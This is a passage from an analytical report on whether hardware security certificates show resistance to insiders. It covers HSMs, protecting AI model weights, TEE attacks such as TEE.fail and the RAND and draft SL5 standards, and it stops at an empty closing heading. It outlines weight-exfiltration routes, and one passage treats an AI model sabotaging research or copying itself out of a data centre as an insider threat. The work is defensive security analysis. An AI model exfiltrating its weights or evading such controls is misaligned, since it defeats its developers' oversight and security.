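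*DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android phones, comes closer to a fair comparison of certified and uncertified hardware. Android can keep keys in ordinary software or in a trusted execution environment, a processor mode isolated from the operating system. Some models also have a StrongBox, a security coprocessor with a Common Criteria certificate. The study ran cryptographic operations on about 600 million devices in spring 2024. On phones with a StrongBox, about half of the tests ran on it and the rest on the uncertified alternative, so phone model and owner were the same for both.

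The certified coprocessors don't appear in the study's tables of the chipsets with the worst random numbers. That is mildly encouraging, but few devices had one (11.5 per cent of the premium and mid-range devices released in 2024), so they had fewer chances to appear. They did have faults. On seven Google and Qualcomm chipsets, exactly half of all attempts to import an elliptic-curve key failed, which suggests that the StrongBox rejected every one. This is a nuisance for app developers but doesn't expose any keys. Moghimi and colleagues examined only the devices' outputs and timing, so the results don't show how well the coprocessors would resist a technician or a dishonest engineer.

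### What a pass is worth if nobody looked

The example of the strict and lenient laboratories assumed that both looked for the flaw. In another invented set of 100 HSM models, 20 have a flaw that a host administrator could use to get the master key.

If the evaluation catches half of these flaws and the scheme rejects the models concerned, 90 models pass and 10 of them are flawed:

10 / 90 ≈ 11 per cent

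Rejecting the ten models lowers the bank's risk from 20 to about 11 per cent. If the vendors repair them instead and all 100 models pass, the risk falls to 10 per cent. If the evaluators never look for this kind of flaw, all 20 flawed models pass and the risk stays at 20 per cent, however strict the laboratory was about everything else. A stricter laboratory or a longer evaluation lowers this risk only if the evaluators try the attacks the administrator would try.

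That calculation assumes that administrator flaws are unrelated to the flaws the evaluators do look for. This may be too pessimistic, because a careless vendor probably makes both kinds of mistake. Suppose that 50 of the models come from careless vendors and 35 per cent of these have an administrator flaw, while only 5 per cent of the other 50 do. The overall risk is again 20 per cent. Now let the evaluation reject half of the careless vendors' models for unrelated reasons, such as a broken cipher. Of the 75 models that pass, 25 are from careless vendors:

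(25 × 0.35 + 50 × 0.05) / 75 = 15 per cent

So a certificate can be weak evidence of how well keys resist insiders, even when nobody tested for insider attacks. This is the best argument for treating the severity correlations as informative, and the good result for configuration management is consistent with it. The argument holds only if evaluations screen out careless vendors. If laboratories let a vendor fix each fault they find and resubmit, the vendor would correct the cipher but leave the administrator flaw in place.

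### A study that could settle the question

Better records would help a little. Vendors already have to watch the public database for flaws in their certified products, so the schemes could ask them to publish which product records they watch, as Janovsky and colleagues recommend. But even a complete database would contain only the flaws that somebody reported, so researchers would have to attack HSMs to find out how well the devices resist insiders.

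To test whether higher grades go with fewer or milder flaws, researchers would need to compare HSMs that do the same job and are of similar age but have different grades, from the same vendor where possible. Two models with the same chip or cryptographic library should count as one, because a single flaw could break both. Researchers should test each model in its certified configuration, and test a second copy set up the way a bank would use it.

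Each attack team would then play one insider. One would get a custodian's login, another would control the host, a third would have the module on a workbench, and a fourth would start with the manufacturer's design documents and open samples. Another team could combine two roles to test collusion. Misusing a key should count as success, as should extracting it. Otherwise, a team that steals PINs through permitted commands would be counted as failing.

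The teams shouldn't know the grades, since people who expect a Level 4 module to resist attack may give up early. Removing the labels would help hide the grade during attacks from the host, but a technician who opens the case and sees a sensor mesh could still guess it. Separate judges who don't know the product should therefore score the effort from the teams' notes. The notes should record hours, skills, equipment and ruined samples, and should separate the work of inventing an attack from the work of repeating it.

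If every team stops after three person-months, an unbroken module is recorded as lasting more than three person-months, not as unbreakable. The results would be plotted as a curve for each grade and type of insider, showing how many modules still protected their keys after each week of work. If the higher grade's curve stays above the lower one's, banks can use grades to rank products. The absolute claim would require almost every module at the grade in question to survive until the end.

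The number of models limits what such a study can detect. If insiders break 30 per cent of models at the higher grade and 70 per cent at the lower, researchers need about 24 models per grade for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They need about 200 per grade for the same chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 20 per cent, and there are probably not that many HSM designs on the market. Only a large advantage would show up clearly, although the recorded hours would add information beyond a count of broken modules.

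Even the smaller version would take 12 person-years for one type of insider, with 24 models in each of two grades and three person-months per model. The host administrator would be the best type to start with, because attacks through commands don't usually destroy the module and FIPS testers don't attempt them. Several banks could lend their spare modules and publish only the totals for each grade, which vendors might accept more readily than a list of broken products.

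## Why protecting a key does not by itself protect model weights

Even if such a study found an HSM that no insider could break, an AI company could keep the key to its best model in that HSM and still lose the model. The company wants to protect the model's weights, a very large file, and has to decrypt them on another machine because an HSM can't run the model.

### From the disk to the accelerator

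A hypothetical company has a 2-terabyte weight file W. It encrypts W under a random 256-bit key K, and an HSM encrypts K under a master key Km that never leaves the device. The disk holds the encrypted weights, E(K, W), and the encrypted key, E(Km, K). Like the bank's database of encrypted keys, these are useless to a thief who cannot use Km.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI security company and an AI developer, describes how a server can get K when it needs to run the model:

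1. The server starts the program that will run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where even the operating system can't read the program's memory. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware signs an attestation document, which contains a digest of the program's code and the temporary public key.
3. The program sends this document and E(Km, K) to a key management service, the software that decides who may use the keys in the HSM.
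4. The service checks the signature and compares the digest with its list of approved programs. If both are right, the HSM decrypts K, and the service returns K encrypted under the temporary public key.
5. The program recovers K, decrypts W and passes the weights to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

Different certificates and different insiders matter at each stage:

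| Place | State of the weights | Certificate that may apply | What insiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk or cloud storage | Encrypted | FIPS 140, for the encryption software | The host administrator can copy the file but can't read it |
| Key service and HSM | Absent (the HSM decrypts only K) | FIPS 140 or Common Criteria, for the HSM | A role holder can request K, or change who may request it; a technician or the manufacturer's engineer can attack the module |
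| Server processor | Readable inside the TEE | FIPS 140 or Common Criteria, for a security chip on the board | The host administrator can start an outdated program; a technician can tap the memory; the manufacturer's engineer may know the attestation secrets |
| Accelerator | Readable in its memory | FIPS 140, for the chip's cryptographic functions | A role holder whose program runs there can send weights out; the manufacturer's engineer knows the debugging features |

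The HSM appears in only one row, and a high grade for it is no evidence about the other three. The table also leaves out the period before K exists. If the company trains its model outside a TEE, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume is normal, the weights exist unencrypted during that period, and anyone who obtains a forgotten backup from then can read it without a key.

### Asking for the key instead of stealing it

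The bank's HSM can keep its master key inside because it does the bank's computations itself, but the AI company's key, K, has to leave the HSM before the model can run. The key service therefore has a command that releases K, and an insider who is allowed to use that command doesn't need to attack the HSM.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that uses its cloud provider's key service. An attacker who controls the company's administrator account finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key protects them. He then edits the key's policy to allow himself to decrypt, and requests decryption. The company's real administrator could do the same without breaking into anything. The HSM would behave as its certificate describes, because the request comes from an account with permission.

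For a bank, a thief who copies a key is worse than one who can only use it. This difference almost disappears with model weights, because a thief who decrypts the file once has all the weights and no longer needs the key.

The company can require two people to approve any change to the policy, and it can log every decryption. For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An unexpected request would then fail, whoever made it. The company could also run its own key service, so that nobody at the cloud provider could edit the policy. But it would have to build that service securely and check attestation documents correctly, and mistakes in either could expose K. Another option is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that K never leaves it. This is awkward if the TEE has no permanent storage, because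 it loses K when it stops.

The company must also remove a program version from the approved list when it finds a flaw in that version. Otherwise, a host administrator can start the old version, get K through a valid attestation and then exploit the flaw. An HSM that accepts old firmware has the same problem.

Attestation also doesn't show that the program it identifies is harmless. An engineer who slips a few lines into the program before it is approved can make it send the weights out, and the digest will match because the company approved that code. Review by a second engineer helps, but the compiled program may differ from the code the reviewer read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and check that they get identical programs.

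### Readable in memory and used by many people

An accelerator needs a weight's actual value to multiply by it. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size. The accelerator reads the weights again for each step of its work, and according to *CloakLM* (2026), encrypting its main memory would slow every access too much. NVIDIA's accelerators therefore hold the weights there unencrypted even in their confidential mode. The chip controls which programs may read that memory, so anyone who gets past this control can copy the weights without K or Km, even if both keys are destroyed at that moment.

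Many people also have good reasons to work with the weights. Engineers train and fine-tune the model, others make it run faster, and researchers study its internal workings. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, found experts sharply divided about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

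RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to all its weights. A customer who asks the model a question needs only the answer. A company could build an interface that offers a few fixed operations and never returns weights, much as an HSM never returns its keys. RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices to do this. Such an interface would suit customers, but a researcher studying the model's internals may need to run new code on the weights every day, and an interface that allows this could also be used to copy them.

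The bank's problem with sequences of commands also applies to accelerators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that current accelerators have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to get the weights out. An accelerator is harder to check than the HSM, which was already too complicated to check by hand with 150 commands, because it has to run whatever programs its engineers write.

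### Eighteen days for the weights, microseconds for the key

Size is the one respect in which weights are easier to protect than a bank's key. Suppose that all data leaving the company's accelerator room must pass through a link that hardware limits to 10 megabits per second. The file contains 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so sending it takes

1.6 × 10^13 / 10^7 = 1.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

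A 256-bit key takes

256 / 10^7 = 25.6 microseconds

An insider could copy the weights out in 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second. The limit on the rate of outgoing data gives the company more than two weeks to notice the theft, and it works against insiders with any login or role, provided they can't change the hardware. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes such a limit for this reason.

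The 18.5 days assume that the thief fills the link completely, which someone should notice. If he hides the weights in a tenth of the traffic, he needs 185 days. If the file stores each weight in 16 bits and he rounds them to 4, he can get a somewhat worse model in 4.6 days over a full link. Ten separate links of 10 megabits per second each would cut the time for the full file to less than two days, so the company has to limit the combined rate of all links.

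The limit also has to leave room for legitimate answers. At six bytes a word, ten megabits per second can carry about 200,000 words of uncompressed text each second, enough for about 5,000 users at once if each receives 40 words a second. That could be enough for a research laboratory, but not for a popular chatbot. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use.

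A limit on the link does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and it does not protect an encrypted copy stored elsewhere. Companies can keep the encrypted weights, E(K, W), in ordinary cloud storage, where security is looser, because nobody can read them without the key. A storage administrator could copy them over several months. The theft would then require only K, which is 32 bytes long, and a colleague with access to K could write it on a card as 64 characters.

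The security of this stolen copy depends entirely on the key, as it does in the bank, so a strong HSM matters a great deal, and so does whatever its certificate shows about its strength. The company can't protect the stolen copy by encrypting its own file again under a new key, because the thief still has the old version. It has to destroy every copy of the old K. If the thief also took E(Km, K), which was probably stored next to the weights, the company must destroy Km too or make sure that the HSM never decrypts the old K for anyone again.

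### TEEs for accelerators

Weights in use need a different protection, which trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to provide against the host administrator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a design in which the server's processor encrypts the memory of the program that runs the model, using keys that the operating system never has. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its connections to the processor and to other accelerators. A remote party checks attestations from both the processor and the accelerator, and the accelerator releases its session keys only after both checks succeed.

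The accelerator's protection depends partly on the processor it works with. According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100, the first NVIDIA chip with the full confidential mode, relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in an Intel or AMD processor. Thiergart and colleagues report that the newer Blackwell chips still depend on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. If someone breaks that TEE, the accelerator's protection may fail too.

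An accelerator could instead contain its own complete TEE. It would fetch K and decrypt the weights internally, so the processor would only pass on data it can't read. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips that removes the processor from the trusted parts in this way. At the other extreme, a company can connect a processor's TEE to an accelerator that has no security features and send the weights over the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this allows some attacks.

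Outsiders have had difficulty checking NVIDIA's design because much of it is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security review of the confidential mode, concludes that it protects most of the data but not always the information about it. For example, the processor encrypts its messages to the accelerator but not the records of where those messages are in memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on servers with eight of the newest Blackwell chips, the cloud provider's software sets up the connections between accelerators before the customer's program starts. The host administrator therefore keeps some influence over a system meant to exclude him. Neither paper reports a theft of weights through these gaps.

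### Three attacks on server memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Together they targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each attack requires physical access, because the attacker has to insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
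| What the interposer does | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted data | Records encrypted data |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| TEEs attacked | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | $50 | Up to $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

The first two devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and The Hacker News (2025) also reports the price of the first. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the device in *TEE.fail* with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

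All three exploit how these processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without being able to decrypt it.

TEE.fail uses this to steal the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. When the processor signs, it fills a small table with multiples of a fixed number. It then cuts the secret random number k into short pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry. The interposer records the encrypted entries as the processor writes them, and later shows which ones the processor reads. If each piece is 4 bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 readings reveal all of a 256-bit k and with it the private key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

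The attack also required changing the server's operating system so that the right data passed through the one memory channel being recorded. It therefore takes either one insider who is both a technician and a host administrator, or two insiders working together. That requirement is still easy to meet in a small data centre, where the same person may well replace memory modules and maintain the software.

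With the stolen key, the researchers could sign attestation documents for programs that ran outside any TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and so passed the check for the accelerator's confidential mode without having its protection. This is worse for the AI company than a tapped server. If its key service accepts an attestation for the approved program from any genuine Intel processor, an insider could attack a server he bought himself, forge the document and receive K from the HSM without anyone touching the HSM or the company's machines.

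None of these attacks targeted the weights in the accelerator. The accelerator's main memory sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. But a thief who obtains K and a copy of the encrypted file doesn't have to read that memory.

### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers don't regard any of this as a flaw in their products. Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and does not plan to register the first two attacks as vulnerabilities. It takes the same position on the third in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasure because SEV-SNP is not meant to stop physical attacks.

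This is a defensible description of what the companies sold. A TEE keeps out the host administrator but leaves the buyer to keep out the technician. IBM took a similar position on the 4758, whose certificate excluded the financial software. Excluding physical attacks matters more for a server than for an HSM, because an HSM with a sensor mesh erases its keys when someone opens it, whereas data-centre technicians open servers and replace memory as part of their job.

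Repairs have been partial. An integrity check on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives some protection against Battering RAM, which redirects memory addresses. But TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, affects those same generations. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software or firmware updates can't fix the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said the same about TEE.fail, because the encryption is part of the chip.

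Intel's older SGX for personal computers used a stronger method, changing the encryption at every write so that the same data never looked the same twice when encrypted. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai thinks waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic in 2026.

The current defense is to check who owns the server. The owner signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the key service accepts attestations only from processors on the owner's list. AMD offers a version for cloud providers, and Intel offers one for its own processors. Sakurai built one that works across manufacturers and adds about five milliseconds to a check. This should stop the insider with a server at home, because a forged attestation still carries the identifier of the processor whose key he stole, which is not on the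 owner's list.

The list does not stop the AI company's technician if he attacks a server on it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, as the technician can, so the company still has to rely on guards, cameras and a second person in the room. Some attacks do not require a technician at all. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract the secret behind the attestation key of an older AMD server processor.

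### What certificates accelerators hold

Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate (number 5446). A technician willing to leave signs of tampering therefore faces fewer required obstacles than with a Level 3 HSM.

FIPS 140 certification levels cover how a module protects its keys, passwords and similar secrets, not ordinary data such as model weights. Even a Level 4 certificate for an accelerator would not by itself require it to erase the weights from its memory. The sealed enclosure would still help by obstructing a thief who wanted the weights. But an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which makes it much harder to wrap in resin and sensor mesh than a bank's HSM.

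Certification is also slow compared with the market for accelerators. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of NIST's list of modules in testing, shows the H100 there from 22 February 2024, and it was still on the list in the summer of 2025, when NVIDIA was already selling Blackwell. NVIDIA's Vera PSC module, apparently a security controller for its newer Vera processor, reached government reviewers on 16 September 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, 2026). For most of that time, an AI company that bought only certified accelerators would have had to run its most valuable models on the previous generation of chips, or would have had no accelerators to run them on.

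## What standards for model weights ask for, and what they could ask for

A company can't keep its model weights from its own staff just by buying hardware with a high enough grade, because no single grade covers the whole path from disk to accelerator. The best-known proposal for securing weights therefore starts from the attacker. In 2024 RAND defined five Security Levels, and a system is at a given level if it can probably stop the attackers listed for it:

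| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

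Each level is a claim that a stated attacker will fail, and FIPS 140 contains no such claim. To help companies reach each level, RAND also published a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. It interviewed 32 experts and had them rate how feasible 38 methods of attack are for each type of attacker. RAND then put each measure against a method in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of using that method. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state would have more than 80 per cent, according to a press statement by RAND (2024).

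A company can therefore be "at SL3" either by having every measure on the SL3 list or by being able to stop a disgruntled employee. The link between the two is based on experts' estimates, and the experts agreed much less about the upper levels than about the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Whether the listed measures would stop an attacker is as uncertain as whether a FIPS-certified module would protect keys from a dishonest custodian.

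RAND said in 2024 that nobody should treat the benchmarks as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) then turned SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a general NIST catalogue, that a company should be able to introduce within six to twelve months. The controls are much easier to act on than a definition, but an auditor can check them off without testing whether an attacker could steal the weights.

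### Where insiders enter the levels

SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that announces SL2 security is therefore not claiming that its model weights are protected from its own employees.

At SL3, the company screens everyone with access to the weights every six months, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Authorised staff may use the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, or in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. At most 50 people may work in such rooms, and at most 20 may copy the weights.

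The SL3 benchmark also includes a test that FIPS 140 lacks. The company hires an elite outside red team to attack it, pays for complicated attacks, and gives the team the system's design, its code and an employee's login. The team can ask for any other access it needs to test other parts of the system. The company must also have two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. The team tests each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system fails the test.

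Some of the measures depend on certified hardware. From SL2 upwards, staff who handle the weights log in with hardware security keys, and RAND gives YubiKeys as an example. Older YubiKeys have the EUCLEAK flaw, which allows someone with the right equipment and skill to clone a borrowed key. Where two people must approve a request, an employee who had cloned a colleague's key might be able to approve his own request in the colleague's name, and the records would show both names.

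The disgruntled employee at SL3 acts for himself. Intelligence services bribe and extort employees, and train agents who then apply for sensitive jobs. RAND points out that a recruit may not know whom he is working for, because the recruiter can invent a cause that appeals to him. An employee with a state's tools and advice falls under SL4 or SL5, so a system that resists insiders at SL3 may not resist the same person after a foreign agency has recruited him.

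SL4 therefore assumes that two employees may be working together. Two people can't physically reach the servers that hold the weights without someone else's approval, and changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that others can notice them. The company also plants software among those servers that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet, and a team starts from the same place and looks for ways out. These tests come closest to answering a worried company's question because they start where a successful insider would already be.

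RAND makes little use of certificates. At SL4 it asks for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services, but does not require the company to be certified. It also asks that TEEs, when available, withstand physical attacks. Server TEEs do not, and RAND noted that accelerator TEEs did not either.

One of RAND's options for storing weights at SL5 is an HSM-like device that holds the weights themselves and allows only fine-tuning and ordinary use of the model. RAND says the device's enclosure should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", presumably a mistake, since the standard stops at Level 4. It also says that conformity may not be enough and recommends consulting national security agencies.

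### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that includes government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from AI companies. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so later versions may well fill some of its gaps.

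The draft describes its attacker in unusual detail. The company should withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access their state has built up over decades.

Against this attacker, the draft specifies a certificate level for one kind of equipment, network encryptors, which encrypt traffic between a company's sites. They must contain modules validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. Every connection needs at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, so that an attacker has to defeat each one.

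Level 3 is a slightly odd match for this job, because much of what it adds over Level 2 concerns someone who opens the case, and an eavesdropper on the cable between two sites never touches it. The certified Fortinet gateway with the fixed seed key failed against this kind of eavesdropper. Level 3 does help against the staff who run the encryptor, because it requires individual logins and stricter handling of keys.

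The second supplier is probably worth more against the eavesdropper than the higher level, though how much depends on what the two boxes have in common. Suppose that each supplier's own design has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and that each box also contains a bought-in cryptographic chip with another 5 per cent chance. One box is then flawed with a probability of

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 10 per cent

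If the two boxes contain different chips, both are flawed with a probability of about 0.0975², or 1 per cent. If they contain the same chip, the probability is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 5 per cent

In that case, the second box only halves the risk. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different manufacturers, but boxes from different manufacturers can still share a chip or software library. Many certified products share components, as those built on the ROCA chip did, so a buyer should ask which chips and libraries each box contains.

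For keys on the accelerator, the draft requires a hardware-protected store that the host can't reach, but it doesn't name a certificate or a level. For cryptography in general, it refers to other government frameworks. The NIST catalogue the draft builds on gives a TPM as an example of such a store, although certified TPMs have leaked their keys. The draft describes the box protecting the cable more specifically than the chip holding the key. This may be hard to avoid for now, since the H100's certificate is only at Level 2.

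Most of the draft's protection against insiders comes from rules about people and buildings:

- Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one must belong to the highest of five vetting grades.
- Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, and anyone below the highest grade needs an escort.
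- Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company screens those in the highest grade again every 13 months.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave the rooms where the weights are in use.

Dual authorisation guards against the role holder, and two-person presence guards against the technician. Both fail if the two people collude, so the NIST catalogue suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. The bandwidth limit still slows a colluding pair who use the network. To guard against the host administrator, the accelerator must block access to its memory. For the manufacturer's engineer, the draft relies on screening suppliers' staff and protecting against tampering during design and production. The AI company can demand these measures in a contract but can't easily observe them.

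The servers that process the weights also need shielded racks, which must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Unlike a FIPS level, this figure measures how much protection the buyer gets. But it applies only to a listener outside the rack, not to a technician who opens the door and picks up the signals with a coil.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list several doubts about the value of certificates. They ask whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against their stated attacker, or whether companies need encryptors with the US National Security Agency's Type 1 certification. They regard Type 1 as the higher standard, but only government bodies and their contractors can get the equipment. They are also unsure whether any number of certified encryptors can secure a long-distance connection against such an attacker.

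The secure buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. In the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, and the Task Force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with accreditation by a government. A FIPS laboratory is at least a separate company from the vendor. But an AI company that accredits its own building, unlike a laboratory, has much to lose if someone steals the weights. Willis Ware's 1970 scheme relied on that kind of motive.

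Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A security officer who reports to the chief executive would find it hard to reject a finished building while competitors are training their next models.

The draft also requires tests in which someone tries to get data out, but it lets the company decide how often to hold them and doesn't specify the testers' skill, starting access or time. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, the company must examine a sample to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. These sample checks are conformity tests, useful for the same reasons as those in FIPS 140 and limited in the same way.

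Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the building as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this threat, and version 0.1 sets no measures specific to it. The bandwidth limit works equally well against a model and a person, but a background check or a second person in the room does nothing to stop a model that is already running on the accelerators. RAND's self-copying software at SL4 comes close to simulating such a model, although a capable model would presumably be more inventive than a test script.

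### A data centre with less to attack

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that companies or governments could build now with proven technology. The facilities would run finished models but not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Formal proofs would cover the most critical components.

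The software in such a facility is fixed, and few people can enter. This removes much of the difficulty of protecting weights, because no engineer needs to run new code on them every day. Formal proof is also more realistic than it was for IBM's financial commands, because there is less to prove and the designers can leave out unneeded features. A proof would still not rule out an attack by a technician with a probe. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limits on connections and software make them unsuitable for most commercial services and for research in which many insiders handle the weights.

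### Laws, codes and company promises

Governments have so far mostly asked companies to explain their security. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but the company chooses the measures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, asks signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, and to include insiders.

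More technical documents are coming. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body. The specification calls for decryption tied to particular hardware and isolation between customers who share an accelerator. It also prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine, so a dishonest host administrator would have to come to the data centre, where someone might see him.

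In the United States, NIST has drafted an analysis of AI data-centre security and took comments until 25 September 2026. It is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications ended up in government contracts. If this one does too, NIST's choice between asking for security features and asking for demonstrated resistance could bind many companies.

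AI companies also publish frameworks describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned in version 2.0 of its framework only SL2 security, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no commitment to any concrete security measure in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both versions date from 2025, and companies revise these documents often, so newer ones may be stricter. Nevo judges companies by RAND's security levels, which he helped write.

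The most detailed of these documents compare as follows:

| | Attacker | Certificate | Attempted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 benchmark | Crime groups, individual insiders | None required | Outside team with an employee's login |
| SL4 benchmark | Leading state-backed groups | None required; controls equivalent to FedRAMP High | Attempts to get data out, starting beside the weights |
| SL5 benchmark | Top-priority state operations | FIPS 140-3 for the enclosure, in one of two storage options | As for SL3 and SL4, plus a search for unknown flaws |
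| Draft SL5 standard | Equivalent of 1,000 people with up to $1 billion | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, for encryptors between sites | Tests at intervals the company chooses |

All four standards specify an attacker and include some form of attempted attack. None requires the company to publish how hard the testers tried, so an outsider who hears that a company has "passed" can't tell whether the testers spent a week or a year on the attack.

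### Certificates as a minimum for components

A standard could require certificates for HSMs, encryptors and similar parts without treating them as evidence that the parts resist insiders. The draft SL5 standard uses FIPS 140-3 this way. Requiring a certificate excludes products with broken ciphers or missing self-tests, and the AI company doesn't have to repeat those checks. The rule is also easy to enforce, because regulators can look up the certificate on a public list and will reach the same answer. The testing laboratories already exist, and the vendor spreads the cost of certification over all its customers.

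The main objection to requiring certificates is that certification would delay new accelerators and urgent security fixes. A standard can avoid the worst delays by requiring certificates only for parts that change slowly, such as HSMs, and by allowing urgent fixes to run uncertified for a limited period. For the chip that stores the keys, a Common Criteria certificate at AVA_VAN.5 would be a more demanding minimum, since a laboratory would at least have attacked the chip.

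Some companies will treat a minimum requirement as all they need to do. Standards writers can make this less likely by stating next to the requirement which insiders the certificate does not cover.

### Certificates as proof of resistance

A law could go further and accept a high grade as proof that a company has protected its weights. A company would then know whether it complied before it spent the money, and a court would not have to judge a technical dispute between experts after a theft. Insurers and small companies without security specialists would probably welcome this too. AVA_VAN.5 offers real but imperfect evidence for one narrow claim, that a stranger with a few months and a stolen chip will fail to extract its key.

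But the certificate would remain accurate even if an insider took the weights through permitted commands or from an accelerator's memory. A company that had bought a certified device would have less reason to pay for dual control or a bandwidth limit, because neither would improve its position in court.

A recent product shows how easily a passing result can suggest more security than was tested. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE developed for AI companies that let customers run their models. It releases a decryption key only to hardware that proves it meets agreed conditions. The public test suite has 91 checks, all of which test the protocol's logic with synthetic certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptography. Passing them confirms that the software works as written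 but doesn't show that the hardware is sound. An attacker who has extracted the signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, can produce signatures that look the same as legitimate ones. OPAQUE points to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem, but a buyer who sees a score of "91 of 91" may miss that caveat.

### Attack tests instead of certificates

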